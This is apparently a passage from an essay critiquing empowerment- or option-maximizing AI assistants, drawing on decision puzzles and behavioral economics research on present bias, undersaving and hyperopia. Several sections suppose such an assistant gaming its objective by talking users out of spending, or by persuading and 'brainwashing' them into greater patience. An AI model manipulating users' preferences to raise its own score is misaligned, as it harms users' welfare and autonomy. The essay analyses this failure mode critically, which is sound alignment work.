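In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock posed a puzzle, which Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints, about a choice with no natural moment to stop waiting. A fine wine normally improves for a while and then goes bad. Pollock imagined a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving forever, and asked when we should drink it. On any given day the wine will be better tomorrow, so a person who always takes the better of the two days never drinks it. (Real bottles cause a milder form of the trouble. Two wine columnists, Fried writes, often heard from readers who wanted advice on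 when to open a treasured one.)

Cliff Landesman's 1995 version concerns a charitable trust. Suppose, for illustration, that a trust has $1 million, that its investments grow by 5 percent a year, and that helping one person always costs $1,000. The trustees could help 1,000 people now, about 1,629 in ten years or about 11,467 in fifty. Waiting another year would always let them help more people, so if they wait every time for that reason, they never help anyone, even if they are neither greedy nor confused.

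Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, call Landesman's puzzle a realistic variant of their own. In theirs, God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven in exchange for one day in Hell. Each evening, as the man is leaving Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell. Each offer is good on its own, but the man accepts them all and spends eternity in Hell, while the number of days he is owed in Heaven keeps growing.

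They propose binding oneself in advance. Someone who can irrevocably commit to stopping after a million offers will do well, even though a million and one would have been slightly better and no number is best. Without that ability, a person who believes that today's choice has no effect on later ones can come to ruin even if every decision they make is rational.

An option-maximizing assistant is poorly suited to provide this remedy. The wine drinker could give the bottle to a friend with instructions to open it on her sixtieth birthday, but she would then lose her other choices about it. Even under the behavior-based measures that can favor a locked savings account, a promise to open the bottle would score poorly because it leaves her with fewer options afterwards.

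Settling for a wine that is good enough does not solve the puzzle either. Peter Vallentyne explains in *Infinity in ethics* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) that a theory that permits a person to stop at a satisfactory result also permits her to wait for the next one, which is more than satisfactory. He thinks the only way out is probably to choose a rule for the whole sequence, such as stopping at a fixed date, and follow it. Pollock himself came to doubt that people should look for a best plan. In *Plans And Decisions* (2005), he recommends a planning process that never ends and has no precise target.

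Impatience also ends the waiting. Suppose the wine gives n units of enjoyment if a woman opens it in year n. If she has a yearly discount factor of δ and no present bias, she waits as long as δ(n + 1) is greater than n, so she opens it in year δ/(1 − δ). This is year 19 if δ = 0.95 and year 99 if δ = 0.99, and it grows without limit as δ approaches 1. Cannell's formula, which equates planning for power with planning for a person's values, becomes accurate in that same limit, so the better power substitutes for what she values, the longer she should wait to open the bottle.

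Present bias, by contrast, leads her to open the bottle too early. If δ = 0.95 but β = 1/2, and she is naive about her bias, she opens it in year 5. Judged from the start by the long-run criterion, this gives her only a little over half the value of waiting until year 19. An assistant that kept her from opening it until then would help her. Critics object that counting options would give the assistant no reason to let her open it in year 19.

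### What a finite life changes

The wine puzzle and the one about Hell work only on a person who will never die. If the woman is perfectly patient (δ = 1) and knows that she will live exactly 40 years, she opens the bottle in year 40. If she doesn't know when she will die, then in year n she should wait another year only if her chance of dying within it is below 1/(n + 1), which is about 3 percent in year 30. Her risk of death rises with age while the threshold falls, so the risk eventually reaches the threshold and she should open the bottle.

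The same reasoning gives the assistant no date at which to stop postponing her spending. Suppose the woman with $1,000 and ten kinds of goods would otherwise have the same wealth for the 40 years she has left. A $100 dinner lowers her empowerment by about 1.5 bits in every remaining year. An assistant that adds up her empowerment over time would count a dinner today as a loss of about 61 bits, and one in her final year as a loss of 1.5 bits. The loss shrinks with each year she waits, and she avoids it entirely by skipping the dinner. Unless the assistant's objective also gives weight to enjoyment, its best outcome is that she dies with the money unspent.

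In *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes described people who keep deferring enjoyment without any machine to encourage them. The "purposive" man, as he called him, cares more about the distant results of his actions than about their quality or immediate effects. He loves his cat's kittens rather than his cat, and loves the kittens only for the sake of the kittens they will have. For him it is always "jam to-morrow and never jam to-day". Keynes thought such a man was trying to win a false immortality for his acts by pushing his interest in them ever further into the future.

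### What an assistant gains from a more patient user

An assistant could raise its score by talking its user out of a dinner, but it could raise it further by making her care less about dinners. If the woman with $1,000 spends $100 a year for five years, she has $500 left and has lost 10 bits. The assistant could argue against each purchase separately, but making her more patient would prevent the whole loss with one change, which would also affect her decisions about everything else she might buy.

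Cannell considered whether an AI devoted to people's empowerment would try to make them less interested in fun, and answered "Yes and no." He thinks it could easily use "some clever words" to steer people toward greater empowerment, and allows that it might have an incentive to change a person's discount rate to match its own. But he denies that it would have any reason to change her long-term goals, and he argues that it would have to keep her recognizably the same person, or it would no longer be empowering her. He expects that any changes it did make would probably be in her long-term interest.

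Steiner replied that an AI that treats identity as a limit can still change a person as far as the limit allows. The commenter who had extended his objection asked how the formula would separate two cases. In one, the AI spends Monday gathering resources and hands them over on Tuesday. In the other, it spends Monday brainwashing someone into being hungrier for power, and from Tuesday on she gathers more resources herself. Cannell answered that a very capable AI would do better to create the wealth directly. That may be true, but it only makes the brainwashing inefficient, and the formula would still allow it. For an assistant that can give advice but can't earn money, persuasion would be the easier method.

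Some of this persuasion would do people good. If the assistant raised the woman's β from 1/2 to 1, she would carry out her plan to save $100 and be better off by the long-run criterion. But an assistant scored on how many options she has would have no reason to stop at 1. With β = 1.3, she would give the future more weight than the present and would sacrifice 10 units of enjoyment now for 8 next month, because 1.3 × 8 is 10.4. She would be richer, and the assistant's score would be even higher. She would also approve of each sacrifice as she made it, so asking her at the time whether she was happy with the advice would not reveal the problem.

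## Whether people save too little, and whether present bias is the reason

The hopeful case for an option-maximizing assistant depends on many people saving less than they should and on present bias being the reason. But undersaving and present bias can each occur without the other. A woman with a low β may retire in comfort because her employer runs a generous pension, and a perfectly patient woman may reach 65 with nothing because she lost her job at 58 and then fell ill.

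### How strong present bias is

How far β is below 1 matters a good deal. The woman who meant to save $100 faced a cost of 10 and a later gain of 15, so she would have followed through at any β above two-thirds. With the same cost and β = 0.94, she would abandon only plans with a gain below about 10.6, which were barely worth making. At β = 1/2, she would abandon any plan with a gain below 20.

Most estimates of present bias come from experiments in which people choose between something sooner and something larger or easier later. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) combined 86 studies to estimate β, which is 1 when there is no present bias and lower when there is more. For money, the estimate was 0.938 (95 percent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) after correcting for researchers' tendency to report the results they expected. For other rewards,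 it was 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857). People showed the least present bias about money, more about tedious work, and the most about things they could consume.

*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019), an earlier meta-analysis, found even less present bias. It covered 220 estimates from 28 articles, all from experiments in which people divide a budget between two dates and earn interest on whatever they leave for the later one. The average β was about 0.98 for money and 0.88 for effort. Correcting for selective reporting brought the average for money very close to 1. Most correction methods put the average for effort between 0.90 and 0.93, although one left no detectable present bias for effort either.

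Experiments with money probably give the higher figures because people who receive $20 today need not spend it today, so the payment may not change what they enjoy that afternoon. Imai and colleagues also found more bias in experiments that handed over the "immediate" payment before people left than in those that promised it by the end of the day. They cite work by Ned Augenblick in which a delay of a few hours substantially weakened the bias. If a few hours make that much difference, a person who decides in the evening what to spend the next day already avoids much of the bias.

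Household finances suggest a much stronger bias. In *Estimating Discount Functions with Consumption Choices over the Lifecycle*, Laibson, Lee and colleagues (2007, revised 2023) used surveys from 1989 to 2013 to study American households headed by someone with a high school diploma but no college degree. They found that 81 percent of households with heads in their twenties carried credit card debt from month to month, as did 66 percent of those with heads in their fifties. Yet the older households with card debt had average net wealth of 4.2 times their income. They borrowed at about 12 percent above inflation while holding assets, such as housing, that earned about 5 percent.

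The researchers simulated households with uncertain incomes, children, Social Security and a risk of death, and searched for the preferences that best reproduced these debts and assets at each age. The best fit was β = 0.50 and δ = 0.99, so a household discounts the coming year by about half and each later year by 1 percent. When they fixed β at 1, the simulation could match real households' wealth or their card debt, but not both.

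That estimate depends heavily on the interest rate assumed for card debt. When Laibson and colleagues assumed 6 percent instead of 12, β came out close to 1, because borrowing at 6 percent while earning 5 is not especially odd. Even at 12 percent, the standard error of 0.13 leaves room for values from about 0.25 to 0.75. The households the estimate describes did save. They built up a good deal of wealth in forms they could not easily spend, and their impatience showed in their card balances.

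A simple model gives a sense of what the range of estimates means for old age. Goda, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Retirement Savings Using Survey Measures of Exponential-Growth Bias and Present Bias*, describe a life in three stages, in which a person earns during the first two and lives on savings in the third. Suppose that her enjoyment grows with the logarithm of what she spends, that δ = 1 and that savings earn no interest. Her spending in old age, as a fraction of what it would be with no present bias, is then

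6β² / [(1 + β)(1 + 2β)]

| Evidence | β | Spending in old age, compared with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments with money | 0.94 | 5% lower |
| Experiments with effort | 0.88 | 10% lower |
| Experiments with other rewards and effort, combined | 0.75 | 23% lower |
| Household finances, college degree | 0.83 | 15% lower |
| Household finances, high school diploma | 0.50 | 50% lower |
| Household finances, no diploma | 0.27 | 78% lower |

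The last three rows come from Laibson and colleagues, who repeated their analysis for each level of education. They also review other research on household behavior, which shows a similar spread. Among people who take out payday loans, for instance, one team estimated β at 0.50 and another at between 0.74 and 0.83. Benjamin Lockwood's survey of this literature put β at about 0.5 for low-income households and 0.9 for high-income ones.

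People also differ within these groups. Goda and colleagues asked 2,315 American adults, weighted to represent the country, about hypothetical payments. They used two series of questions to find the sum in 12 months that a person considered as good as $100 today, and the sum in 24 months that she considered as good as $120 in 12 months. If these sums were $150 and $170, her δ would be 120/170, or 0.71, and her β would be 100/(0.71 × 150), or 0.94. The average β in the sample was 1.02. About 57 percent of people had a β below 1, which indicates present bias, and the rest showed no present bias or gave the future extra weight.

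Some of that 43 percent is noise, since each series had only five questions and no money was at stake. But data on real spending also point to large differences between households. Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel, whose work Laibson and colleagues also describe, tracked how unemployed people cut their spending when their benefits ran out. The pattern fitted a population in which a quarter of households had β = 0.5 and the rest β = 0.9.

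The average in that population is 0.8, but no household has that value. An assistant that matched its push to the average would use a strength of 0.2 (1 − 0.8), which is less than half of what the more biased quarter needs and twice what the others need.

### When impatience is really confusion

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, doubt that the usual experiments with money measure impatience well. In those experiments, people discount heavily over short delays but much less per month over long ones. Economists usually attribute this pattern to people's preferences, but Enke and colleagues asked whether it might arise because delayed payments are hard to value.

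The researchers also tested the same arithmetic without any waiting. Instead of valuing $50 in 12 months, people valued "$50 shrunk 12 times", by 4 percent each time, with the money paid immediately. The right answer is about $31, whatever a person's time preferences. But people undervalued money shrunk a few times and overvalued money shrunk many times. As the number of steps grew, the discount they applied per step fell 86 percent as much as it did with delays. When the researchers fitted the β–δ model to these answers, they got β = 0.85, although anyone who calculated correctly would have β = 1.

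People who erred in one direction on one task tended to err in the same direction on the other, with a correlation of 0.34. The pattern was concentrated among people who doubted their own answers or changed them when the same question came up again. It was only a tenth as strong among choices with neither sign of confusion. The pattern grew stronger when the problem was made harder, for example by writing each sum of money as a calculation and giving people 25 seconds to choose.

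Some present bias remained in these tests. The researchers also took choices between today and a later date and delayed both dates by four or six months. People's annual discount rates then fell by about three to four percentage points, as present bias predicts. The change was unrelated to how unsure people were, and it did not appear when they valued shrunken money. So people seem to have a real but modest attachment to the present, along with a good deal of miscalculation.

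Present bias and difficulty estimating how savings grow call for different help. Better information does not cure present bias, though a nudge or an account that restricts withdrawals might help. But if a woman spends $100 because she can't work out what it would be worth in thirty years if she saved it, an assistant could tell her. Pressure might get her to save more, but it wouldn't help her judge when she had saved enough.

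Pushing people to be patient could also make some mistakes worse. People who were unsure of their answers looked less patient than confident people over short delays, but more patient over delays of several years. An assistant that always pushed for patience would reduce the first error but increase the second, and retirement saving involves some of the longest delays people consider.

Unsure people are also easier to steer. In *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, Enke and Graeber found that people who worried about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. This is encouraging if the advice is right, but if an assistant never stopped recommending patience, the people most likely to comply would be those least able to tell when it had gone too far.

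These experiments weaken the case for inferring a low β from the pattern of people's answers about money. But they used hypothetical sums or food delivery vouchers, so they don't explain why a household carries a credit card balance for years even though a bill arrives every month.

### How many people save too little

Counting undersavers requires a standard for how much saving is enough. A common one is the replacement rate, which is a person's retirement income as a share of their earnings before retirement. Measures of this kind compare what people are on course to receive with what they would need to keep their standard of living. McKay (2025), in *Saving for retirement in America*, cites an estimate from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College that 40 percent of the American working population are not saving enough to maintain their lifestyle.

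Life-cycle benchmarks suggest less undersaving. In *Are Americans Saving "Optimally" for Retirement?* (2006), John Karl Scholz, Ananth Seshadri and Surachai Khitatrakun calculated the optimal wealth for each household in a large sample, given its earnings history, taxes, pensions, and risks to health and income. They compared these targets with the households' actual wealth in 1992, as they approached retirement. Fewer than 20 percent had less than their target, and most of those fell only slightly short.

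Children account for part of the disagreement. Suppose a couple with two children spends $80,000 a year, or $20,000 per person, and lives on $50,000 after the children leave. A rule that sets the target at 75 percent of earlier spending, or $60,000, would count them as undersavers, even though they now have $25,000 each instead of $20,000. The true gain is smaller, because people who share a home save money. A life-cycle calculation can account for the change in household size, which a single replacement rate for everyone can't do.

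The life-cycle approach has its own weakness, because its targets depend on how patient the researcher assumes people to be. When Laibson and colleagues assumed people had no present bias, their estimate of δ fell from 0.99 to 0.96. Enjoyment thirty years away has a weight of 0.74 at the first value and 0.29 at the second. A benchmark built on the lower value would treat some of the effect of present bias as an ordinary taste for spending early, and so set a lower savings target.

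Many of the households of 1992 could also count on traditional pensions, which pay an income for life without requiring the worker to decide anything. Employers have since largely replaced these with individual accounts. In the survey by Goda and colleagues, about 65 percent of adults of all ages had some retirement savings, and those who did had a median of $40,000. According to McKay, about a third of private-sector workers have no retirement plan at work, and only 45 percent of people who have not yet retired expect to be comfortable when they do.

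Those figures don't show that people are making mistakes. Taha Choukhmane, an economist at MIT whom McKay interviewed, thinks policymakers are too quick to conclude that people save too little. How much a person needs depends on how long she lives, how healthy she is and how her investments do, and she knows none of these in advance.

Young workers can have good reasons to save nothing. Jason Scott, John Shoven and colleagues, in *Can Low Retirement Savings Be Rationalized?* (2020), argue that low saving can fit a standard life-cycle model, particularly for young people whose pay will rise and for low earners whose Social Security benefits will replace a large share of their income. If a 25-year-old earns $40,000 and expects to earn $80,000 at 45, saving for that age moves money from a year when she has less to a year when she has more. With logarithmic enjoyment and δ = 1, a dollar is worth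 twice as much to her now as at 45. Saving it until then makes sense only if it at least doubles, which takes a return of about 3.5 percent a year above inflation. An employer's matching contribution could make saving worthwhile, but her low saving is not evidence of a low β.

Others have no money to spare. Each year, about 13 percent of Americans aged 25 to 55 take money out of a retirement account early and pay a penalty, typically 10 percent, according to research by Choukhmane that McKay describes. John Sabelhaus and colleagues found that people are more likely to do this in the year after a divorce or a fall in income of at least 10 percent. Paying the penalty may be better for them than missing the rent, so an early withdrawal isn't necessarily a sign of impatience.

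Axel Börsch-Supan, Tabea Bucher-Koenen and colleagues surveyed Americans aged 60 to 79 for *Saving Regret and Procrastination* (2023), and more than half wished they had saved more earlier in life. Procrastination and other psychological traits explained relatively little of the difference between those with regrets and those without. Unemployment, poor health, divorce and similar shocks explained much more. This suggests that present bias is not the main cause, since if it were, procrastinators should have had many more regrets than other people.

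A woman who loses her job at 55 may wish she had saved more at 40, even if she saved a sensible amount given what she knew then. Her regret reflects bad luck. If ten women all saved enough to cover such a loss, several would never need the money. An assistant that built up her savings would have protected her, but unemployment insurance might have done so at a lower cost to everyone else.

The survey doesn't clear procrastination altogether. People may not recognize the trait in themselves, and a few questions measure it imperfectly, which would make its effect look smaller than it is. Still, a count of people with regrets is a poor count of people with present bias. (Some people regret having saved too much, a separate problem with its own literature.)

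### How much of the shortfall comes from present bias

Goda and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence, because they measured people's present bias and their retirement savings in the same survey. They also measured another possible cause of low saving, the neglect of compound interest. At 5 percent a year, $100 grows to $432 in thirty years. Someone who ignores interest on interest would expect $250, and someone with the average degree of neglect in the sample would expect about $293. Even a patient person who made this mistake would think saving less worthwhile than it is.

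Neglect of compounding was more common than present bias. About 32 percent of people ignored compounding almost completely and another 39 percent underestimated it. Around 20 percent judged it accurately, and 9 percent overestimated it, which could lead to mistakes in the opposite direction. The two biases were almost unrelated. Only about 8 percent of the sample had neither present bias nor a mistaken view of compounding.

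The researchers then compared people's savings, holding constant income, education, age, attitudes to risk, financial literacy and performance on a short reasoning test. A person whose present bias was one standard deviation greater (about 0.2 in β) had about $19,000, or 10 percent, less in retirement savings at age 65. A person whose neglect of compounding was one standard deviation greater had $20,000, or 11 percent, less. Goda and colleagues estimate that people would have about 12 percent more in retirement savings if both biases disappeared.

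Removing the two biases would raise retirement savings modestly, by less than $12,000 a person on the sample's average of about $97,000. That would help many people who are close to having enough for a comfortable retirement, but it would not give a saver with $40,000 enough to live on for twenty years.

The true effect could be much larger. Short surveys measure β with a lot of error, so some people who score as present-biased are not, and the two groups look more alike than they are. Goda, Levy and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Time Preferences and Exponential-Growth Bias in Retirement Savings*, an earlier version of the research, tried to correct for this and found that removing both biases might raise savings by as much as 70 percent. The gap between 12 and 70 percent shows that the total effect is still very uncertain.

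Researchers also cannot randomly assign people a level of present bias, β, to measure its effect. But the data fit the theory in some respects. People with more present bias made lower regular contributions to their retirement accounts and held more of their wealth in housing, which is hard to spend on impulse. People who neglected compounding did not contribute noticeably less, but they used more payday loans, as expected of people who underestimate what debt costs. In theory, present bias can also increase saving. Goda and colleagues cite models in which naive people save too much because they expect to retire early and then don't.

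Present bias and neglect of compounding call for nearly opposite treatment. Someone who knows she has present bias can gain from locking in a savings plan while retirement is still far away. Someone who neglects compounding makes her worst estimates when retirement is furthest off, so she does better if she can revise her plan as the date approaches. An assistant using the original measure of empowerment would advise against every lock, which might suit the person who neglects compounding but fail the one with present bias.

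### Procrastination over study and skills

Studying has no agreed benchmark like the replacement rate, so researchers mostly test whether students study less than they planned and whether present bias predicts how well they do. In an experiment published in 2022, Cheung, Tymula and Wang had 697 high school students from low-income families in China choose whether to receive money and food on an earlier or a later date. The students made some choices in advance and others on the earlier date itself. They took 7 percent more of the money and 4.2 percent more of the food on the earlier date when they chose that day than when they chose in advance.

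The students' time preferences also predicted their academic performance, drinking and smoking. This makes it plausible that present bias affects schoolwork, though the correlation doesn't show that it does. Enke and colleagues list a study by Marco Castillo, Jeffrey Jordan and Ragan Petrie in which children's patience, measured in an experiment, predicted whether they would graduate from high school. But patience reflects δ as well as β, and a student who leaves school early because her δ is low isn't breaking any plan.

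Experiments with tedious work resemble homework more closely. Laibson and colleagues cite three, all with college students, that estimated β at 0.89, 0.83 and 0.82. These values look too high to explain much neglect of valuable skills. The bookkeeper who could take a year's course would give up 1 unit of enjoyment now and gain 1.9 later, so she would enroll at any β above about 0.53.

But nobody has to decide on a whole course at once. Suppose she only has to fill in the application today, and can do it next week instead. The course has a net benefit to her of 0.9 units, where one unit is a year's enjoyment, and with δ = 0.95 a week's delay lowers that value by only about 0.0009 units. If she is naive and has β = 0.83, she will put off the application whenever filling it in would take away more than 0.0043 units, or about a day and a half of enjoyment. She will face the same choice next week,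 so a mild bias can keep her from a course worth most of a year's enjoyment if the first step is unpleasant and has no deadline.

The usual experiments, in which chance decides which choice counts, may also understate present bias in choices such as whether to study tonight. Reddinger (2025), in *Temptation*, had workers divide roughly thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing once two days ahead and once when the work was about to begin. Present bias was far greater when the choice was certain to take effect than when it might not take effect. An evening of study is certain to be tedious tonight, so people may put it off more readily than they put off tasks in the usual experiments.

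In one respect, present bias seems to explain why people put off learning skills better than it explains undersaving, because the obstacle to learning is often a small, identifiable chore. An assistant could fill in most of the application or suggest a deadline without favoring learning over everything else the bookkeeper might do with her year.

### Who fits the diagnosis

The estimates from household finances suggest that present bias is strongest among people with less education and lower incomes. These people also have the most other reasons to save little. They more often run short of cash, they are less likely to have a retirement plan at work, and Social Security will replace a larger share of their earnings. Someone who looked only at their bank balances could easily conclude that they are impatient when they are short of money.

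An assistant that counted options would tend to make a related mistake. In the toy model, it would put the most pressure to save on people with the least money, whether they had strong present bias (a low β), an unpaid bill or a salary about to double.

A better sign of present bias is a plan that someone makes and then drops when nothing has changed. Suppose a woman resolves every month to pay off a card that charges 12 percent. She has the money on payday but spends it on things she had not planned to buy. If she has seen what the debt will cost her over five years, neither a lack of cash nor confusion explains her spending. A push would probably help her, though it should be toward paying off the card before saving in a retirement account that earns 5 percent. The same push would only make the month harder for a neighbor who has the same balance because his car broke down and he needs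 it to get to work.

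## Whether people already put off enjoyment too long

Some people who could afford holidays, dinners out and other pleasures keep putting them off and later wish they hadn't. Psychologists call this hyperopia, or excessive farsightedness. The economist George Loewenstein has argued that hyperopia, like shortsightedness, is a self-control problem (cited in Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh, 2019). An assistant that pressed such people to save would make their problem worse, so it matters how many there are and why they wait.

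### Choosing a treat over more money

Kivetz and Simonson (2002), in *Self-Control for the Righteous*, asked airport travelers which prize they would want if they won a lottery: a luxury, such as a massage or a cruise, or cash worth at least as much. Across 15 versions of the question, the median share who chose the luxury was 24 percent, even though cash looks like the better choice because the winner could spend it on the luxury or on anything else.

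Some people who choose a treat over a larger amount of cash may be answering carelessly, so the researchers ran a comparison with groceries. Of 56 travelers, 25 percent preferred a $70 massage or facial to $80 in cash. Of 77 others, only 9 percent preferred $70 of grocery credit to $80 in cash. The massage was not the more popular prize, since 63 percent of a third group chose the groceries over it. The answers make sense if people expect to spend any cash on necessities, because they would then buy groceries anyway but not the massage. Subtracting the 9 percent as an estimate of careless answers leaves about 16 percent who seem to have been committing themselves to a treat.

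The researchers also ran a real lottery in which 122 women chose between an $80 spa treatment and $85 in cash. Eighteen percent chose the spa when the draw was a week away, and 36 percent did when it was 14 weeks away. Another 124 women made the same choice hypothetically and explained it. Of the 40 who chose the spa, 83 percent said it would make them enjoy themselves or that they would otherwise spend the money on necessities. One wrote, "If I took the cash, it would end up going into the rent."

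About half of the women who took the cash explained that it was worth more, left them more options, or something similar. An option-maximizing assistant would always reason this way, and it would have advised all 40 women who chose the spa against it. That advice might have been right for some of them. A woman who is behind on her rent probably needs the $85 more than a massage, and her choice of prize doesn't show how she would have felt about it afterwards.

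Guilt may explain why people find it easier to choose a treat in advance. Suppose a woman with β = 1/2 feels 5 units of guilt when she pays for a massage and 8 units of pleasure when she has it a week later. On the day she pays, the guilt has its full weight and β halves the pleasure, so the massage is worth −5 + 4 = −1 and she turns it down. If she decides well ahead, β halves both, and the massage is worth −2.5 + 4 = +1.5. Her present bias leads her to treat herself too little because the unpleasant part comes first. The model fits the lottery only loosely, since β discounts one week and 14 weeks equally. Kivetz and Simonson think the sacrifice feels less concrete, and so less painful, the further off it is.

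### Regret about missed pleasure

*Repenting Hyperopia* (Kivetz and Keinan, 2006) compared people's regrets about recent and distant choices. In one study, 69 students recalled either the winter break that had ended a week earlier or the previous year's. On five-point scales, they rated their agreement with three statements that they should have enjoyed themselves, traveled or spent more, and three that they should have studied, worked or saved more. Students recalling the recent break agreed more with the statements about work, by 0.5 points, while those recalling the previous year's break agreed more with the statements about fun, by 0.7 points. Among 24 alumni recalling breaks from 40 years earlier, the lean toward fun was stronger than in either student group.

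The students also rated their regret on a scale from 1 (too little self-control) to 7 (too much), with 4 as an even balance. The average was 3.6 for last week's break and 4.2 for last year's, so the regret about too little self-control seems to have faded over a year to a roughly even balance.

In another study, 63 travelers and park visitors each recalled a time they had chosen work over pleasure, or the reverse. Keinan and Kivetz repeated this with 80 students in *Remedying Hyperopia* (2008). The table shows average regret from 1 (none) to 7 (a lot).

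| | Last week | At least five years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Chose work (travelers and park visitors) | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Chose pleasure (travelers and park visitors) | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Chose work or study (students) | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Chose pleasure (students) | 2.8 | 2.2 |

In both groups, people felt more regret about old decisions to work than about recent ones. But the students felt almost as much regret about old decisions to enjoy themselves, and all the regret was mild, with every average below the middle of the scale.

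The researchers attribute the change to guilt, which fades, and a sense of having missed out, which grows. Among the travelers and park visitors, guilt about choosing pleasure was 3.4 for last week's choices and 1.7 for old ones, while the sense of having missed out by working rose from 2.9 to 4.3. A rival explanation comes from the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec, who found that in the short run people regret things they did, and in the long run things they failed to do. But going to work and going to a party are both things people do, so on that account regret about both should fade, whereas regret about working grew.

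Keinan and Kivetz also tested whether thinking about distant regret changes what people buy. They let 122 students choose a lottery prize, either a $30 drugstore voucher or a year's subscription to an entertainment magazine. Of those who first considered which choice they would regret in ten years, 68 percent chose the magazine, compared with 34 percent of those who considered the next day and 40 percent of those who considered neither. The researchers asked 57 people on a bus to a shopping mall a similar question about clothes. Those who thought ten years ahead later said that 43 percent of their purchases were things they wanted but didn't need, compared with 26 percent for those who thought about the next day. In a Thanksgiving study of 74 students, those who imagined looking back after 40 years spent $134 on average, and those who imagined looking back after a week spent $93, though a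 gap that size could easily be due to chance.

These experiments show that a question can change what people buy, but not that the buyers ended up better off. The people who looked furthest ahead chose more treats, which complicates the idea that looking further ahead leads people to save. An assistant meant to help its user save money would do better to ask how she will feel tomorrow than how she will feel in the distant future.

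Regret about missed enjoyment has an advantage as a guide to welfare when it is felt years later, because self-interest can't easily explain it. A woman of 60 still benefits from the work and saving she did at 20, whereas the parties she went to are long over. If anything, self-interest should make her wish she had worked harder, not that she had gone to more parties.

Her judgment has weaknesses too. If she studied through every winter break and then had a good career, she can wish she had taken a trip without considering that she might then not have had that career. She may also remember the few times she missed something special for work and forget the many times she missed only a dull evening. Asking people which of two choices they would regret more can also make their regret seem strong when they would feel hardly any. In *Repenting Hyperopia*, 78 percent of one group of train travelers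 said that in five years they would regret choosing a fruit salad more than choosing a chocolate cake, but probably few of them would still think about a fruit salad by then.

The answer also depends on what people are asked to look back on. Many older Americans wish they had saved more, but this doesn't contradict the alumni's regrets, since a person can wish she had taken one more trip and also had a larger pension. In Harvard Magazine's *The Poor Payoff of Pleasure Postponed*, Keinan says that taking the long view sometimes favors work, as when someone expects that in ten years she will wish she had finished a project on time. Regretting a missed pleasure years later is better evidence that the pleasure was worth having than that the person saved too much over her life.

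### Pleasures with no deadline

People also miss pleasures they feel no guilt about and have already paid for. In research published in 2010, Suzanne Shu and Ayelet Gneezy gave 64 undergraduates certificates for cake, half valid for three weeks and half for two months. Ten of the 32 students with the shorter deadline used theirs, but only two of the 32 with the longer one did. A gap this large would occur by chance in about one in 45 such experiments. People had predicted the reverse, and Gift Shop Magazine (2009) quotes the researchers' conclusion that more time makes people expect to do something enjoyable but makes them less likely to do it. According to The National's *A message to you*, students with the two-month certificates said they had kept meaning to go.

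The cake experiment was small, but other tests by Shu and Gneezy had similar results. CUBIC's *#80 Someday Never Comes* reports that people visiting a city for two weeks saw more of its sights than people who had lived there for a year. People were also less likely to use free movie tickets with later expiration dates, and they procrastinated more when they had more tickets.

Present bias can make people put off enjoyment, because many pleasures need some arranging first and people delay the arranging. When a pleasure is ready to enjoy, present bias can instead make people take it too early, as in O'Donoghue and Rabin's example of the free film ticket. Suppose a woman with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 wants to go out for a dinner worth 20 units to her. She must first find a date and a babysitter, a chore worth −2 units, and the dinner would follow a week later. If she does the chore today, the plan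 is worth −2 + 10 = 8 to her. If she leaves it until next week, the later dinner is worth half a unit less, but β now halves the chore as well, so the plan is worth (−2 + 19.5)/2 = 8.75. She therefore decides to wait, and if she is naive about her bias, she makes the same decision every week.

In general, she waits whenever

(1 − β)h > βd

Here h is the hassle of arranging the dinner and d is what she loses by having it a week later. With β = 1, the left side is zero and she arranges the dinner at once. A check is similar, since its owner has to go to the bank to get the money. Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales (2007), in *Procrastination and Impatience*, measured procrastination by how quickly people cashed their checks.

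The naive woman acts when there is a deadline, because in the last week she compares a plan worth 8 with no dinner at all. Present bias therefore can't fully explain the cake experiment, since it would lead both groups to wait until the last week and then go in similar numbers. People also eat the cake so soon after walking to the café that β should hardly affect the comparison. Shu and Gneezy's explanation is that people expect to have more free time later. When later comes, they are just as busy, and someone with two months has more chances to make this mistake and more time to forget the certificate.

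Waiting can also make people more demanding. UCLA Anderson Review describes research by Shu and Sharif on people who save a treat for the perfect occasion. Some end up using a concert pass just before it expires, on a band they don't much like. *Lost time undermines return behavior* (Hagen and O'Brien, 2025) reports five experiments in which the longer people had gone without something they enjoyed, the more they put off returning to it, partly because they wanted the return to be "extra special". If so, each postponement makes the next one more likely, and an assistant that talked someone out of one dinner might lead her to miss several.

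An accumulating assistant would also add to the delay more directly. Suppose it makes keeping the price of the dinner for another week feel like a bonus of 1 unit. The woman with β = 1/2 then has even more reason to wait, and so does a woman with no present bias, who would otherwise have arranged the dinner at once. To her, a dinner arranged today is worth 18 units and one arranged next week is worth 17.5 + 1 = 18.5. She would face the same comparison every week, as with the ever-improving wine, because money, unlike a certificate, has no expiry date to force a decision.

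Both women would get their dinner sooner if the assistant found the babysitter. With h = 0, even the one with β = 1/2 prefers the earlier date, which she values at 10 units, compared with 9.75 for the later one. But an assistant that only counted options would have no reason to find the babysitter.

### Working for chocolates no one could take home

People may also earn more than they can enjoy. In *Overearning*, Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2013) had people listen to pleasant piano music at a computer. They could press a button to interrupt the music with a short burst of unpleasant noise, and enough presses earned them a chocolate. Afterwards they could eat as many of their chocolates as they liked but couldn't take any away, so they had no reason to save for later or for anyone else.

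People who earned a chocolate for every 20 button presses earned 10.7 on average and ate 4.3. Those who needed 120 presses per chocolate earned 2.5. By these averages, the first group pressed the button about 214 times and the second about 300 times, so earning chocolates six times as fast reduced work by less than a third. The first group needed only about 86 presses to earn the chocolates they ate. The researchers call this mindless accumulation, meaning that people work until they are tired instead of stopping when they have enough.

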